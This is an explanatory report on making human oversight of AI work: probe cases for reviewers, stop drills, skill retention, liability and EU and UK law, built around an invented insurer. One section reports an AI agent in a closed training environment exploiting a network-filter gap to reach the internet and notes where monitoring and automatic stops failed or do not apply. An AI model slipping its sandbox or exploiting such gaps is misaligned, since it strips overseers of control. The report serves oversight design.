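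The two sets of results probably differ because the tasks do. A T is easy to recognise once someone looks at it, so a student who expects more targets finds more of them and seldom reports one by mistake. A fuzzy disc is ambiguous, so a reader who expects more targets reports more false ones as well as more real ones. Many AI errors are similarly ambiguous. Deciding whether a patient is well enough to lose home nursing takes judgement, so the insurer should expect probes to make reviewers reject some additional sound recommendations. It could limit these rejections by including difficult but correct cases among the probes and giving feedback on those too.

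### When to give feedback

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications on visual search for rare targets. Rarity made people more reluctant to report a target but did not reliably change their ability to recognise one. This reluctance was stronger in studies that told people after every trial whether they had been right, which at first seems to count against hidden test cases.

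The likely explanation is that when targets are rare, most of that feedback confirms that there was nothing to find, and each message strengthens the expectation that the next case will be clean. Feedback on probes alone has the opposite effect, because every message is about an error that was there. The insurer should tell a reviewer immediately when she misses a probe and show her the error, but not send a confirmation after every sound case she approves. Summaries at the end of a batch may be harmless. Caruso and colleagues found no reliable effect from them, but had only six results, all from one publication.

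Feedback may matter less than the probes. In the fourth Michigan State experiment, probes without feedback still helped students find the letter that appeared in most of the probes, but the letter that appeared in only a fifth of them became easier to find only with feedback. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* recommends immediate feedback anyway, partly because people who never learn that they missed a probe have no reason to think that errors are more common.

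### Errors nobody has foreseen

An organisation can plant only the errors it can imagine. The Michigan State results suggest that probes do little to help reviewers find other kinds, and a catch rate measured with familiar errors is not a reliable guide to the catch rate for unfamiliar ones. Suppose 30 real errors occur in a month, 18 of familiar kinds and 12 of a new kind. The team catches 60% of the familiar errors, or about 11, and 10% of the new ones, or about one. The insurer again sees 12 overrides and a probe score of 60%, and estimates that eight errors got through, although 18 did.

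Varying the probes may help to some extent. Chen and Howe cite an experiment in which people became better at finding a rare tool when a different tool appeared often. Seeing a water bottle often did not help them find a rare gun. Probes may therefore help reviewers catch a whole category of errors if reviewers see those errors as the same kind of thing. The insurer could use several versions of "the summary leaves out something important" instead of always using a summary that leaves out breathing trouble. It should also turn every new error found through appeals, complaints or audits into a probe.

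Training can also start from what a sound output looks like. *Improved X-ray baggage screening sensitivity with 'targetless' search training* reports four experiments in which beginners learned to recognise 14 categories of safe items without studying threats, and could then search simulated baggage effectively. A reviewer trained similarly would know what a sound recommendation to end nursing must contain, and would notice a missing part even if nobody had predicted that omission. But documents are very different from luggage, so the insurer would need to test this on its own reviewers.

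Random audits give more reliable evidence than probes about completely new kinds of error, because an auditor who reworks a few approved cases from the original records doesn't need to know in advance what errors to look for.

### How probes and override records go wrong

A manager worried about rubber-stamping might require a minimum number of overrides. If the insurer set the minimum at 0.5% of cases, its reviewers would have to reject 50 recommendations a month. With only 20 real errors, at least 30 of those rejections would be of sound recommendations. The quota would also distort the estimate of missed errors. With 50 overrides and a 60% catch rate, the formula would give 33 missed errors in a month that had only 20 errors in total. The formula should include only correct overrides, so someone has to check each one.

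A low override rate is still a reason to investigate. According to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019), the UK regulator wanted organisations to flag reviewers who routinely agree with an AI system and cannot show that they have genuinely assessed its outputs. It also wanted reviewers to be confident that they could override the system without being penalised. A quota for overrides would replace pressure to agree with pressure to disagree, and reviewers can give in to either without reading the case. In later guidance, the ICO asks organisations to log the reasons for overrides, which makes token rejections easier to spot.

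Easy probes are tempting because they give the team a high score, give the manager a good result to report to the board, and lower the estimate of missed errors. The person who writes the probes should therefore not be the person whose performance they measure. A score close to 100% is a reason to make the probes harder before treating it as a success.

Extra false alarms caused by probes can do more harm than the errors that probes help to catch. If the insurer's reviewers wrongly reject 1% of sound recommendations and probes triple that rate, they will wrongly reject about 200 more each month. If each takes an hour to settle by hand, that is more than one person's full-time work. The insurer should start recording wrong rejections a month before the first probe so that it has a baseline.

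Reviewers may also come to see probes as traps. Being open about the probes makes this less likely, and some evidence suggests that people can welcome them. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites airport research in which screeners said that projected threats made the job more engaging. Airports that used projected threats also detected more threats than airports that did not. Unrealistic probes undermine these benefits, because a reviewer who thinks a test is silly will learn nothing from failing it.

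The most damaging misuse is to collect scores for training and later use them to punish individuals. With 40 probes a month, each of the five reviewers sees only eight. Even if all five catch 60% of errors in the long run, there is about a 61% chance each month that at least one of them will catch three or fewer of the eight. A manager who disciplined the lowest scorer would usually be punishing bad luck. Reviewers who know this might protect themselves by rejecting anything doubtful, or by warning each other about probes they have recognised. The insurer should state in writing, before the first probe, who can see individual scores and what they may lead to. Extra training is a reasonable response to several months of low scores, and American and European airports use it too.

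Finally, an organisation can run probes for years and learn little from them. Some American airports did not submit their threat image results between 2009 and 2014, although policy required it. GAO also found that officials did not systematically analyse test results for national trends that could have improved training. Probes are useful only if someone is responsible for reading the results and has the authority to change the check.

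## Rehearsing takeovers and emergency stops

Probes test whether an overseer notices a fault in a case she is already reading. To take over or stop a system, she must also decide to act on incomplete information, remember how to do it, and finish before the harm occurs. A test driver may have only seconds, and an overseer in any field may never have taken over or stopped a system at work. *The Doing* (2021), a review of research on skill retention, describes the same difficulty in the armed forces, where soldiers must stay ready for tasks they may never perform for real in their careers.

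People can notice a fault and still fail to deal with it, so a test that measures only noticing can overstate how well they would respond. In one simulator study, airline pilots remarked on almost every instrument failure, but many then strayed from their assigned altitude or let the aircraft slow almost to a stall.

### Which flying skills last

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues asked 16 working airline pilots, who averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours, to fly a Boeing 747-400 simulator with different amounts of automation. Only two said they still sometimes practised with both the autopilot and the flight director (a display that shows the pilot how to steer) switched off. None still practised navigating without the flight computer.

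The pilots' ability to steer by hand had lasted well. During arrival and approach, their accuracy did not depend significantly on how much automation they used or how recently they had practised.

The pilots had much more trouble keeping track of the flight. When the researchers took away the flight computer, nearly all of them could still operate the older radio navigation equipment, but only one completed the arrival, the approach and an abandoned landing without a significant error. Four did not set the final approach course printed on their chart, and three descended below the minimum altitude. Casner and colleagues attribute the more serious errors to pilots who did not check the chart, work out where they were and decide what had to happen next.

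The researchers then secretly disabled the warning system and introduced three instrument faults. When the altimeter lagged, all 16 pilots said something was wrong. Five did not check the other altimeters, which were working, and 12 strayed more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude. In another test every airspeed reading was wrong, as happened on Air France 447 in 2009. Fifteen pilots slowed down until the stall warning went off. Most then lowered the nose, as they should, but only five added thrust.

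Pilots whose minds wandered more often during the session made more navigation errors and took longer to recover from the false airspeed readings. Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots who stop following what the automation does gradually lose the ability to do it themselves. However, they tested each pilot only once, so the weaker pilots may never have been any better. The main evidence that these skills decay is an experiment they describe, published in 1971, in which researchers trained pilots to proficiency, stopped them flying for four months and tested them again. The pilots could still handle the controls, but were significantly worse at recalling procedures, tracking their position and recognising abnormal situations.

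Stopping an AI system depends almost entirely on skills of this second sort. Pressing the button is easy, but the overseer must also remember the procedure, work out what the system has been doing and recognise which of several readings is wrong.

### Colonoscopy after AI

The medical evidence is newer and more disputed. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues, published in a *Lancet* journal, of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. The centres had introduced AI that highlights possible growths during a colonoscopy. The researchers compared colonoscopies performed without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 procedures before and 22.4% of 648 after.

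The study's design cannot show that AI erodes doctors' skills, although many people took the result as proof that it does. *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that nobody assigned patients at random, and that a seasonal change, an existing trend or a different mix of patients could explain the fall. The later procedures also took place while the same centres were routinely using AI. A doctor who had AI on Monday but not on Tuesday might look less carefully on Tuesday without having lost any skill.

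A Norwegian trial found no such decline after doctors stopped using AI. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. They counted how often a doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
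|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The less experienced doctors found more polyps with the AI. After adjusting for differences between patients, the researchers found that neither group had become significantly better or worse at working without it.

The trial weakens the case for skill loss but does not refute the Polish result. Its 95% interval for the experienced doctors still allows a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the one in Poland. Using the AI also made no measurable difference to what these doctors found, so they may not have relied on it enough to lose any skill. Three of the less experienced doctors performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the final phase.

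For beginners, AI might even help. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report that doctors who trained with AI did better in their later colonoscopies than doctors who trained without it. Their study was retrospective and included only six doctors.

Skill loss from medical AI is therefore plausible, but nobody has established how large or how common it is. Finding a polyp is closer to a reviewer's daily work than to an emergency stop, and the pilots are a better comparison for emergency stops. A deployer can run a drill to see how well its own staff perform now, without waiting for researchers to settle the dispute.

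### How other industries require practice

Aviation, nuclear power and automated trading all have legal rules on practice or testing. The table summarises American rules for airline captains and reactor operators, and EU rules for firms that trade by algorithm, as they stood in 2025.

| Subject of the rule | Interval | What the test covers | After a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline captains (US) | Simulator training or a check every six months, with a check at least once a year | Instrument approaches, engine failures, abandoned landings and other manoeuvres | The captain may not fly for the airline until they pass |
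| Nuclear reactor operators (US) | An operating test every year, and a written exam within a training cycle of at most two years | Running the plant in normal, abnormal and emergency conditions | The regulator may require further training before the operator returns to duty |
| Algorithmic trading firms (EU) | A self-assessment and a test of continuity plans every year | Trading systems and controls, including an orderly shutdown | The firm must promptly correct the problems |

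Many large American airlines follow an approved alternative programme with its own schedule. Since 2019, American airline pilots have also had to practise flying by hand without reliable airspeed readings, the failure that gave Casner's pilots so much trouble.

Some of these intervals reflect what researchers know about forgetting. Casner and colleagues note that a pilot can go almost two years without flying and still fly alone in good visibility. For flying on instruments, which depends more on procedures and reasoning, the limit is six months.

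The rules for pilots and reactor operators require each person to be tested, and a person who fails can lose the right to work until they have improved. The trading rules instead require the firm to have a shut-off that can cancel all its outstanding orders at once, but a firm could have an excellent shut-off and a night-shift employee who would hesitate to use it. An emergency stop for an AI service can fail because of the switch or the people responsible for using it, so the deployer has to test both.

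### How fast AI developers can stop a system

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) set out a rule for serious alerts about models in training or testing. If monitoring detects that a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. The teams should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This default is sensible because people who are unsure would otherwise tend to let the job run while they investigate.

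A month later, a real stop took much longer. Stan (2026) gives the timeline in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*. On 20 September, an agent in a closed training environment found a gap in the network filter and began sending questions to an outside chatbot. An alert went off about 12 minutes after the first successful question, and an employee acknowledged it three minutes later. The training run should have stopped automatically but did not. Staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert. If the 30-minute rule applied to this alert, they overran it by about two hours. If they had measured only the time to acknowledgement, the response would have looked excellent.

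Eight days after the incident, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. The company cited aviation and nuclear power as examples to follow, but acknowledged that AI developers would find it hard to be as rigorous as those industries.

In November, OpenAI's *Control Room* described a faster way to stop research jobs, using a central system that tracks them and halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 describes the steps in *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026). The monitoring system sends the job's identification number to Control Room. The next time the job requests output from the model, the software checks whether the job still has permission to run, and refuses the request if it does not. The delay occurs because the software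 stores permissions briefly before checking them again. If Control Room breaks down, or somebody switches it off or tampers with it, the software refuses all requests from the jobs it covers until service returns.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, gives a wider account of the company's safeguards. According to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), training now takes place without an internet connection, and a job stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has got online.

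The 35 seconds begin when a person or the monitoring system decides to stop the job. If the employee in September had been able to order such a stop on acknowledging the alert, the run would have ended within 16 minutes of the agent's first successful question, instead of after more than two and a half hours. The company would have spent all but 35 seconds of those 16 minutes waiting for the alert or for someone to respond to it.

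Control Room covers OpenAI's research jobs. The company has separate arrangements for its public services, and a deployer that builds on them should not assume that OpenAI will stop a misbehaving agent. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Misalignment monitoring*, the protection depends on how the deployer's software connects to the model. OpenAI's system can block a conversation from continuing on some connections but can only alert the deployer on others, and this monitoring does not cover requests through the Chat Completions interface. Setting up alerts does not turn on automatic stopping. The deployer therefore needs its own way to stop an agent and someone on duty to use it.

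### When a working stop comes too late

A stop prevents a harm only if

detection time + decision time + shutdown time < time until the harm can no longer be undone

Suppose an update to the insurer's AI system makes it leave breathing trouble out of patient summaries. The five reviewers approve about 60 recommendations an hour, and one in ten of these ends a patient's nursing. Every day at noon, the insurer sends the morning's decisions to the nursing agencies, which immediately reassign their nurses. A drill based on this fault might produce the following invented timings.

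| Time | Event | Minutes since previous event |
|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | The faulty update goes live | |
| 10:10 | A reviewer notices an omission and reports it | 70 |
| 10:35 | The duty manager reads the report | 25 |
| 11:50 | A director agrees to a stop | 75 |
| 12:05 | The manager finds the right login and gives the order | 15 |
| 12:05:35 | The system stops | 0.6 |

The switch worked, but by noon about 180 decisions had gone out, and about 18 of them ended a patient's nursing. Faster shutdown software could have saved at most 35 seconds. If the manager had been authorized to decide alone and had taken 15 minutes, the system would have stopped at 11:05, with almost an hour to spare. The insurer could also give itself more time by sending decisions out at the end of the day, which might cost less than any improvement to the stop.

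Some systems act too fast for even a rehearsed human response. An agent that takes two actions a second would take 70 more during a 35-second shutdown, so the deployer needs automatic limits on what it can do before a person responds. Takeovers can leave even less time. A car at 100 kilometres an hour travels about 140 metres in the five seconds a safety driver might need to regain control.

### A drill for an AI service

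*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) makes preparation the first stage of its framework for responding to incidents with advanced AI models. A deployer can prepare most usefully by rehearsing the whole shutdown, from the first sign of trouble to the restart.

Before the first drill, the insurer should name one person on every shift who may stop the system without asking anyone, and a deputy for when that person is away. Both need a working login and a written statement of their authority. A technician should also test the stop switch during a quiet hour, to make sure it works before people gather for the drill.

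Staff should know that drills happen but not when. An organiser picks the date and starts the drill with a sign that staff could plausibly see in a real failure, such as a call from a nursing agency about a patient who is obviously still ill. If the drill started with a message headed "system failure", staff would not have to recognise the failure themselves, which is the hardest part of the job. The faulty cases, like probes, should be test files that can never take effect. The organiser also needs a way to call off the drill and an agreed phrase for telling everyone that a real problem has begun.

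The organiser should record when the fault began, when someone first noticed it, when the named person took charge, when that person gave the order and when the last output appeared. An overall time alone would not show which step caused the delay. In the invented example, the manager spent 75 minutes waiting for a director, and training reviewers would not shorten that wait.

The drill should continue after the system stops, because people hesitate to stop a service if they have nothing to replace it. The insurer's safest fallback is to keep paying for every patient's nursing until a person has decided the case. But if a careful manual review takes 15 minutes, five reviewers can complete about 160 cases a day, while about 480 arrive. After a week the backlog would be around 1,600 cases, and managers would be under pressure to restart a system that nobody had repaired. The insurer needs to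 discover this in a drill, while there is time to arrange extra reviewers.

Afterwards, everyone involved should go through the timings together and ask what held up each step. Nobody should face a penalty for being slow or for stopping a system that turned out to be sound. An employee who expects trouble over an unnecessary stop will wait for the director's agreement. As in aviation, the insurer can still keep someone who repeatedly struggles off the duty rota until they have had more training, provided it treats this as ordinary preparation and leaves drill times out of appraisals.

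Research gives only rough guidance on how often to repeat drills. The pilots in the 1971 experiment had lost important skills after four months, which suggests that each named person should take part about once a quarter. But four drills a year provide little evidence of reliability. Four successes in a row would not be surprising even if the stop failed about half the time. The insurer can test the switch itself far more often by automating the test on a copy of the system. After 52 successful weekly tests, a failure rate above 6% would be unlikely, at least under the test conditions.

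### Costs and unexpected failures

Drills cause the insurer little disruption. Eight people drilling for two hours every quarter would use 64 working hours a year, and each drill would delay about 120 decisions that can safely wait. A service that sorts emergency calls cannot stop for practice. Its operator could rehearse on a copy, or switch off the AI for a small share of calls at a quiet time with extra staff on hand, although both make the drill less realistic. If drills are frequent, staff may also mistake a real alarm for another exercise.

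Detection can cost far more than drills. OpenAI estimates that its expanded monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the monitored models use to produce their output. Under the 30-minute rule, alerts that staff cannot quickly dismiss also interrupt research. A deployer with less money may have to accept slower detection, and should then look for ways to delay irreversible actions.

Practice may also prepare people only for the failures they practise. Seven of Casner's 16 pilots said their regular airline training at least sometimes included puzzling instrument readings, but they did no better than the others on any of the three faults. Casner and colleagues suggest that airlines may rehearse a few familiar failures and leave pilots unprepared for the rest. The study could easily have missed a modest benefit, because it had so few pilots and relied on their own reports of how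 much they had practised. The result is still a good reason to vary the drills.

One way to do this is to take away something staff expect to have. Casner's team disabled the warning system, and an insurer could run a drill in which no alert arrives. In other drills, the automatic stop could fail, as it did at OpenAI in September, the named person could be on a plane, or the login service could be down. Some drills should involve an odd but harmless signal, so that staff do not learn to stop the system whenever anything looks unusual.

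Practising an emergency stop is useful even for faults that nobody predicted, because if the fallback is safe, the insurer's manager can stop the system first and find out later what went wrong. A pilot or safety driver who takes over, by contrast, has to understand enough of the problem to keep control while it continues. Designers can make this easier by giving the system a safe state that a person can choose without diagnosing the fault, such as having the car pull over by itself.

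## Settling duties, authority and liability before a failure

In the insurer's drill, the manager waited 75 minutes for a director because nobody had settled who could stop the system. A real failure exposes many such gaps at once, and everyone involved then has a reason to remember their own duties narrowly. People can agree more easily on who must do what, and who pays if something goes wrong, before a failure has given them anything to defend.

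### A weak clause and a better one

Suppose the insurer's entire policy on its AI system is "The reviewer is responsible for all outputs." This places the only duty on the person with the least control over the system. Nobody has to give her enough time, train her, measure what she misses or act on the result. "Responsible" also has several meanings, so a manager can later pick whichever is convenient.

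A better policy gives each duty to someone who can carry it out.

| Duty | Who holds it |
|---|---|
| Read the nursing notes before ending a patient's nursing, and reject any recommendation they do not support | The reviewer |
| Allow 15 minutes for each of these cases, and train reviewers on real faults | The head of claims |
| Stop the system when something looks wrong, without asking anyone | The duty manager on each shift |
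| Measure the catch rate and report it every month | The quality manager |
| Repair the check or restrict the system within five working days if the catch rate falls below 50% over three months | The operations director |
| Compensate patients for wrong decisions, without recovering the money from a reviewer who acted in good faith | The insurer |

The reviewer can perform her duty under this policy. If her time runs out, she leaves the case undecided and the insurer keeps paying for the nursing. The quality manager should not report to the head of claims, whose results depend on how fast reviewers work.

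The 50% trigger allows for chance variation. At 40 probes a month, three months give 120 results. With that many, a team that catches 60% of errors in the long run would fall below the trigger only about 1% of the time, while a team that catches 40% would do so about 98% of the time. Without a set threshold and a deadline, a poor catch rate may lead only to discussion.

The EU's code of practice for companies that develop general-purpose AI models divides duties in a similar way. According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), these companies must assign responsibility for risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance, and provide the staff, money, information and computing power to carry out these duties. The code does not cover an insurer that only uses AI, but the insurer could still adopt the rule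 of providing resources for every duty. Gaube and colleagues likewise separate the people who correct single outputs from those who track a system over weeks and can have it retrained.

Job titles alone are weak evidence of human oversight. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, describes teams that point to an organisational chart as their evidence. The insurer would do better to keep the rota that shows 15 minutes per case, the training records and the history of a few real rejections. People with an oversight title may also lack the power to change anything. The EDPS gives the example of the algorithm that the British exams regulator Ofqual used in 2020, which gave about 40% of students lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had an external advisory group, but the group could not change how Ofqual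 applied the algorithm.

After the man's fall, an insurer with the weak clause finds the reviewer's name in the log and blames her. An insurer with the better policy has to check the rota. If reviewers were handling a hundred cases a day, the head of claims had broken a duty before the reviewer opened the file. If the catch rate had been below 50% since the spring and the system was still ending people's nursing, the operations director has to explain why. But if the reviewer had her 15 minutes and never opened the notes, which mentioned the man's breathing trouble, she failed in a duty she could have met. The better policy then makes it easier to hold her to account, because she cannot blame the workload.

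### Who pays for the harm

An internal policy cannot reduce what the insurer owes the patient, who never agreed to it. In many legal systems, employers must also pay for harm that their employees carelessly cause at work. The weak clause therefore has little effect on who compensates the patient, but it may determine who loses their job.

Claims for compensation often depend on negligence, the failure to take reasonable care. American courts often assess this with the Learned Hand formula, named after a judge. Leaving out a precaution is negligent if

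B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of harm and L the size of the loss. Suppose the insurer could have a nurse phone every patient before ending their nursing. At €10 a call and 1,000 such cases a month, B is €10,000. If the calls would prevent six wrong decisions a month, each causing €5,000 of harm on average, they would avoid €30,000 of losses, and the insurer looks negligent for not making them. The reviewer does not, because she had no power to arrange the calls.

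In *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, the lawyer Htin applies the formula to overseers and finds that B can be practically infinite. If a hospital buys an AI tool because it detects tumours that doctors cannot see, a doctor cannot check its results by looking harder. Htin argues that a regulator who requires a task that people cannot reliably perform is "effectively mandating a breach of duty". The insurer's weak clause also requires its reviewer to perform such a task.

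Htin would instead require deployers to design checks around human abilities and train operators for failures. Developers would have to show that their systems are robust enough to oversee, and both would have to monitor for failures and report them. If a system caused a harm that nobody could explain, courts would presume the developer negligent unless it showed that it had followed a recognised risk management process. This would help patients who cannot reconstruct what happened inside a model. However, a company could avoid the presumption by completing every step of a recognised standard and still sell a system whose overseers catch one error in ten, so a court would learn more from probe results.

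Under strict liability, a company pays whether or not it was careless. Htin prefers negligence, partly out of concern that strict liability would hold back open-source development. A deployer can still accept strict liability voluntarily. If the insurer promises to compensate patients without proof of fault, an injured patient does not have to sue to establish whose mistake it was, and the insurer has a direct financial reason to raise the catch rate.

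The insurer can try to recover some of the money from its supplier. The contract should require the supplier to announce updates and disclose known errors, and should settle who pays when an update causes harm. Software suppliers commonly cap their liability, so the insurer needs to know before signing how much of a loss it would have to bear itself. Patients may also be able to sue the supplier directly. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must write into national law by 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. Under the directive, a court can presume that a defect caused the harm if technical complexity makes this excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that it is likely.

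### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act divides duties between the deployer of a system and its provider, the company that develops it or markets it under its own name. The Act's rules on human oversight cover high-risk systems, such as tools that sort job applications or assess borrowers, but they do not apply yet. According to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*, an amending regulation took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before many of the rules were due to start. The high-risk rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, which include recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026. The rules were delayed partly because technical standards were missing, and only one had appeared by October.

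Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider's main duty is to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively. The provider can build safeguards into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system safely. The provider must also enable them to "remain aware" of automation bias, which is a modest requirement given that the programmers in *Looks Fine to Me* knew the limits of their tests and still missed most of the silent defects.

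The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If a deployer has reason to think that using the system as instructed may endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend the system and promptly inform the provider and the authorities. Deployers must also keep the logs they control for at least six months. This minimum may be too short for the insurer, since a patient could complain later.

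Neither article places a duty on the overseer personally. An overseer's duties come from an employment contract, professional rules and the general law on negligence and crime.

| | Provider | Deployer | Individual overseer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping the system | Build in a safe way to halt it | Give someone the authority to use it, and suspend a system that presents a risk | Use that authority when the agreed signs appear |
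| Competence | Explain what the system can and cannot do | Choose, train and support overseers | Take part in training, and report when the check is impossible to carry out |
| Faults | Make it possible to detect them | Monitor the system, report serious incidents and keep logs | Report faults and near misses |
| Main source of the duty | Article 14 | Article 26 | Contract and professional rules |

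Neither article sets a minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch. Article 14 requires that people can oversee the system "effectively", which arguably calls for some evidence that they succeed. But a deployer could train its reviewers and give them written authority without ever finding out what they miss.

The Act is more specific about systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before a deployer acts on it, although the law can exempt police and border authorities. Either person can block a match, which avoids the problem with majority votes. Two people who each catch 40% of false matches would together catch 64% if their mistakes were independent, but the figure is probably lower because they look at the same misleading photograph.

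A deployer cannot avoid the high-risk rules by adding a reviewer. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026) quotes the Commission's draft guidelines, under which human involvement "has no effect on the classification of the system as high-risk". It also notes that a company putting its own brand on another provider's high-risk system takes on the provider's obligations.

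The insurer may find it hard to tell whether its system is high-risk. Annex III lists systems that public authorities use to decide on essential benefits, including healthcare, and systems that assess risk and set prices for health insurance. A private insurer's tool for ending an existing benefit does not clearly fit either category, so the insurer should get legal advice and record its reasoning.

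### Meaningful human involvement in data protection law

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. A deployer that can name a human decision-maker avoids these restrictions, so it has a reason to keep a reviewer even if the reviewer does nothing useful.

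European regulators tried to prevent this in 2017 with guidelines that require human involvement to be more than "a token review" (quoted in Rijo, 2026, *Explaining automated decision-making*). They also expect the reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the decision and to consider all the relevant data. In 2023 the EU's highest court ruled in the SCHUFA case that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. By similar reasoning, a court might find that the insurer's software makes the decisions if reviewers almost always follow its recommendations.

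In its 2025 paper on human oversight, the EDPS recommends a "presumption of automation by default" where people rely heavily on a system's advice, meaning that deployers should treat the system as if it operated by itself. The EDPS does not claim to interpret the law in this paper, but the presumption is prudent for any deployer with an override rate close to zero.

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €825 million because software had suspended or removed drivers who were suspected of fraud or had low customer ratings. According to Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026), the investigation covered 2018 to 2022 and followed complaints from 171 French drivers. Uber has appealed. The authority found no human review at all, so the case does not settle how much review is enough.

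If a decision falls under Article 22, the deployer needs the person's explicit consent, a contract that makes the automated decision necessary, or a law that allows it. If the deployer relies on consent or a contract, the person can demand human intervention, give their own view and contest the decision. A deployer can use health data in such decisions only with explicit consent or for reasons of substantial public interest. The insurer's system depends on health data, so a finding that its reviewers only rubber-stamp recommendations could make the whole arrangement unlawful.

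The UK relaxed its version of these rules on 5 February 2026, and organisations there can now generally make significant automated decisions if they provide safeguards. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance* quotes the regulator's description of the change, "from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards". Strict limits remain for health and other sensitive data, so a UK insurer would gain less from the reform than a shop that screens job applicants.

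The British rules still depend on whether a decision had meaningful human involvement. According to Chambers, an employer must ensure that a person has the ability to influence the decision and the authority to change it before it takes effect. Review on appeal therefore cannot make the original decision a human one. The ICO's draft *ADM impact assessment* (2026), published in May, found evidence that organisations apply the test inconsistently. The regulator began consulting on new guidance in March, but its *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still described the guidance on automated decisions as forthcoming in November. Until the final version appears, a deployer's best evidence of meaningful involvement is probably a record of how long reviewers spend, what they can see, how many probes they catch and what happens when they reject an output.

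### Protecting the person in the driving seat

When an authorised car drives itself, the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 treats the person in the driving seat as a "user-in-charge", who generally commits no offence through the way the car drives, even if it speeds or drives dangerously. A company called the authorised self-driving entity is responsible to the regulator for the car's driving and can face fines or lose its authorisation. Under a separate 2018 law, the car's insurer compensates victims first and can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault, such as the manufacturer.

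The protection has limits. Users-in-charge must be fit to drive and remain responsible for matters such as insuring the car. The car can issue a transition demand, a request to take over within a set period. The protection ends when that period does, although the car must still be able to deal safely with a person who does not respond. Drivers who use ordinary driver assistance get no protection, because they are still supposed to watch the road.

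In 2025 the government said it aimed to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027, so courts have yet to deal with disputes over handoffs. But the Act shows that a legislator can define when a person's responsibility begins, instead of leaving them responsible throughout. The insurer could similarly make reviewers answerable only for cases that reach them with the agreed evidence and time, and accept responsibility for everything else. To copy the rest of the scheme honestly, it would have to show that its system works safely when nobody is checking, as the car's developer must.

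### Green's case against oversight rules

In a 2022 paper, Green examined 41 policies that called for human oversight of government algorithms and argued that the approach itself is flawed. Research suggests that people cannot do what these policies expect of them, so the policies make faulty tools look acceptable without fixing them. An agency that would struggle to defend an algorithm on its merits can point to the official who has the final say, and blame that official when something goes wrong.

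Green proposes that agencies should have to justify using an algorithm at all and produce evidence that the planned form of human oversight is likely to work. The public would then review this case, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only after democratic approval. This would shift the burden of proof to agencies from critics, who at present usually have to show that oversight has failed, often after people have been harmed.

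One reply is that an unreliable check can still prevent a great deal of harm. If the insurer's system makes 20 errors a month and its reviewers catch 60% of them, they stop 12 wrong decisions. If the insurer abolished the check because it missed the other eight, those 12 patients would receive wrong decisions too.

The reply assumes that the system would be equally good with or without the check. Green's concern is that the check makes a worse system acceptable. Suppose that without reviewers the insurer would have insisted on a system with only 20 errors a month, but with reviewers in place it buys a cheaper one with 60. They catch 36 of these, and 24 get through, more than if there had been no reviewers and a better system. In general, a check with catch rate k reduces the number of errors that get through only if its presence raises the system's error rate by a factor of less than

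1 ÷ (1 − k)

At a catch rate of 60%, the system can make up to 2.5 times as many errors before the check does more harm than good. At 10%, the limit is only about 1.1 times. A check with a low catch rate is therefore worth having only if it barely affects which system the organisation buys and how carefully the organisation tests it. The size of this effect is uncertain, because the evidence on how oversight rules affect those choices is weaker than Green's evidence that people miss errors.

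Defenders of human checks can also reply that the checks preserve a route of appeal, since a person who has lost a benefit needs somebody who can listen and reverse the decision. This is a good reason to employ people to hear appeals, but they need not be the people who approve the outputs. A token approval step may make appeals harder under the GDPR, because the deployer can claim that a human made the decision and so the right to contest automated decisions does not apply.

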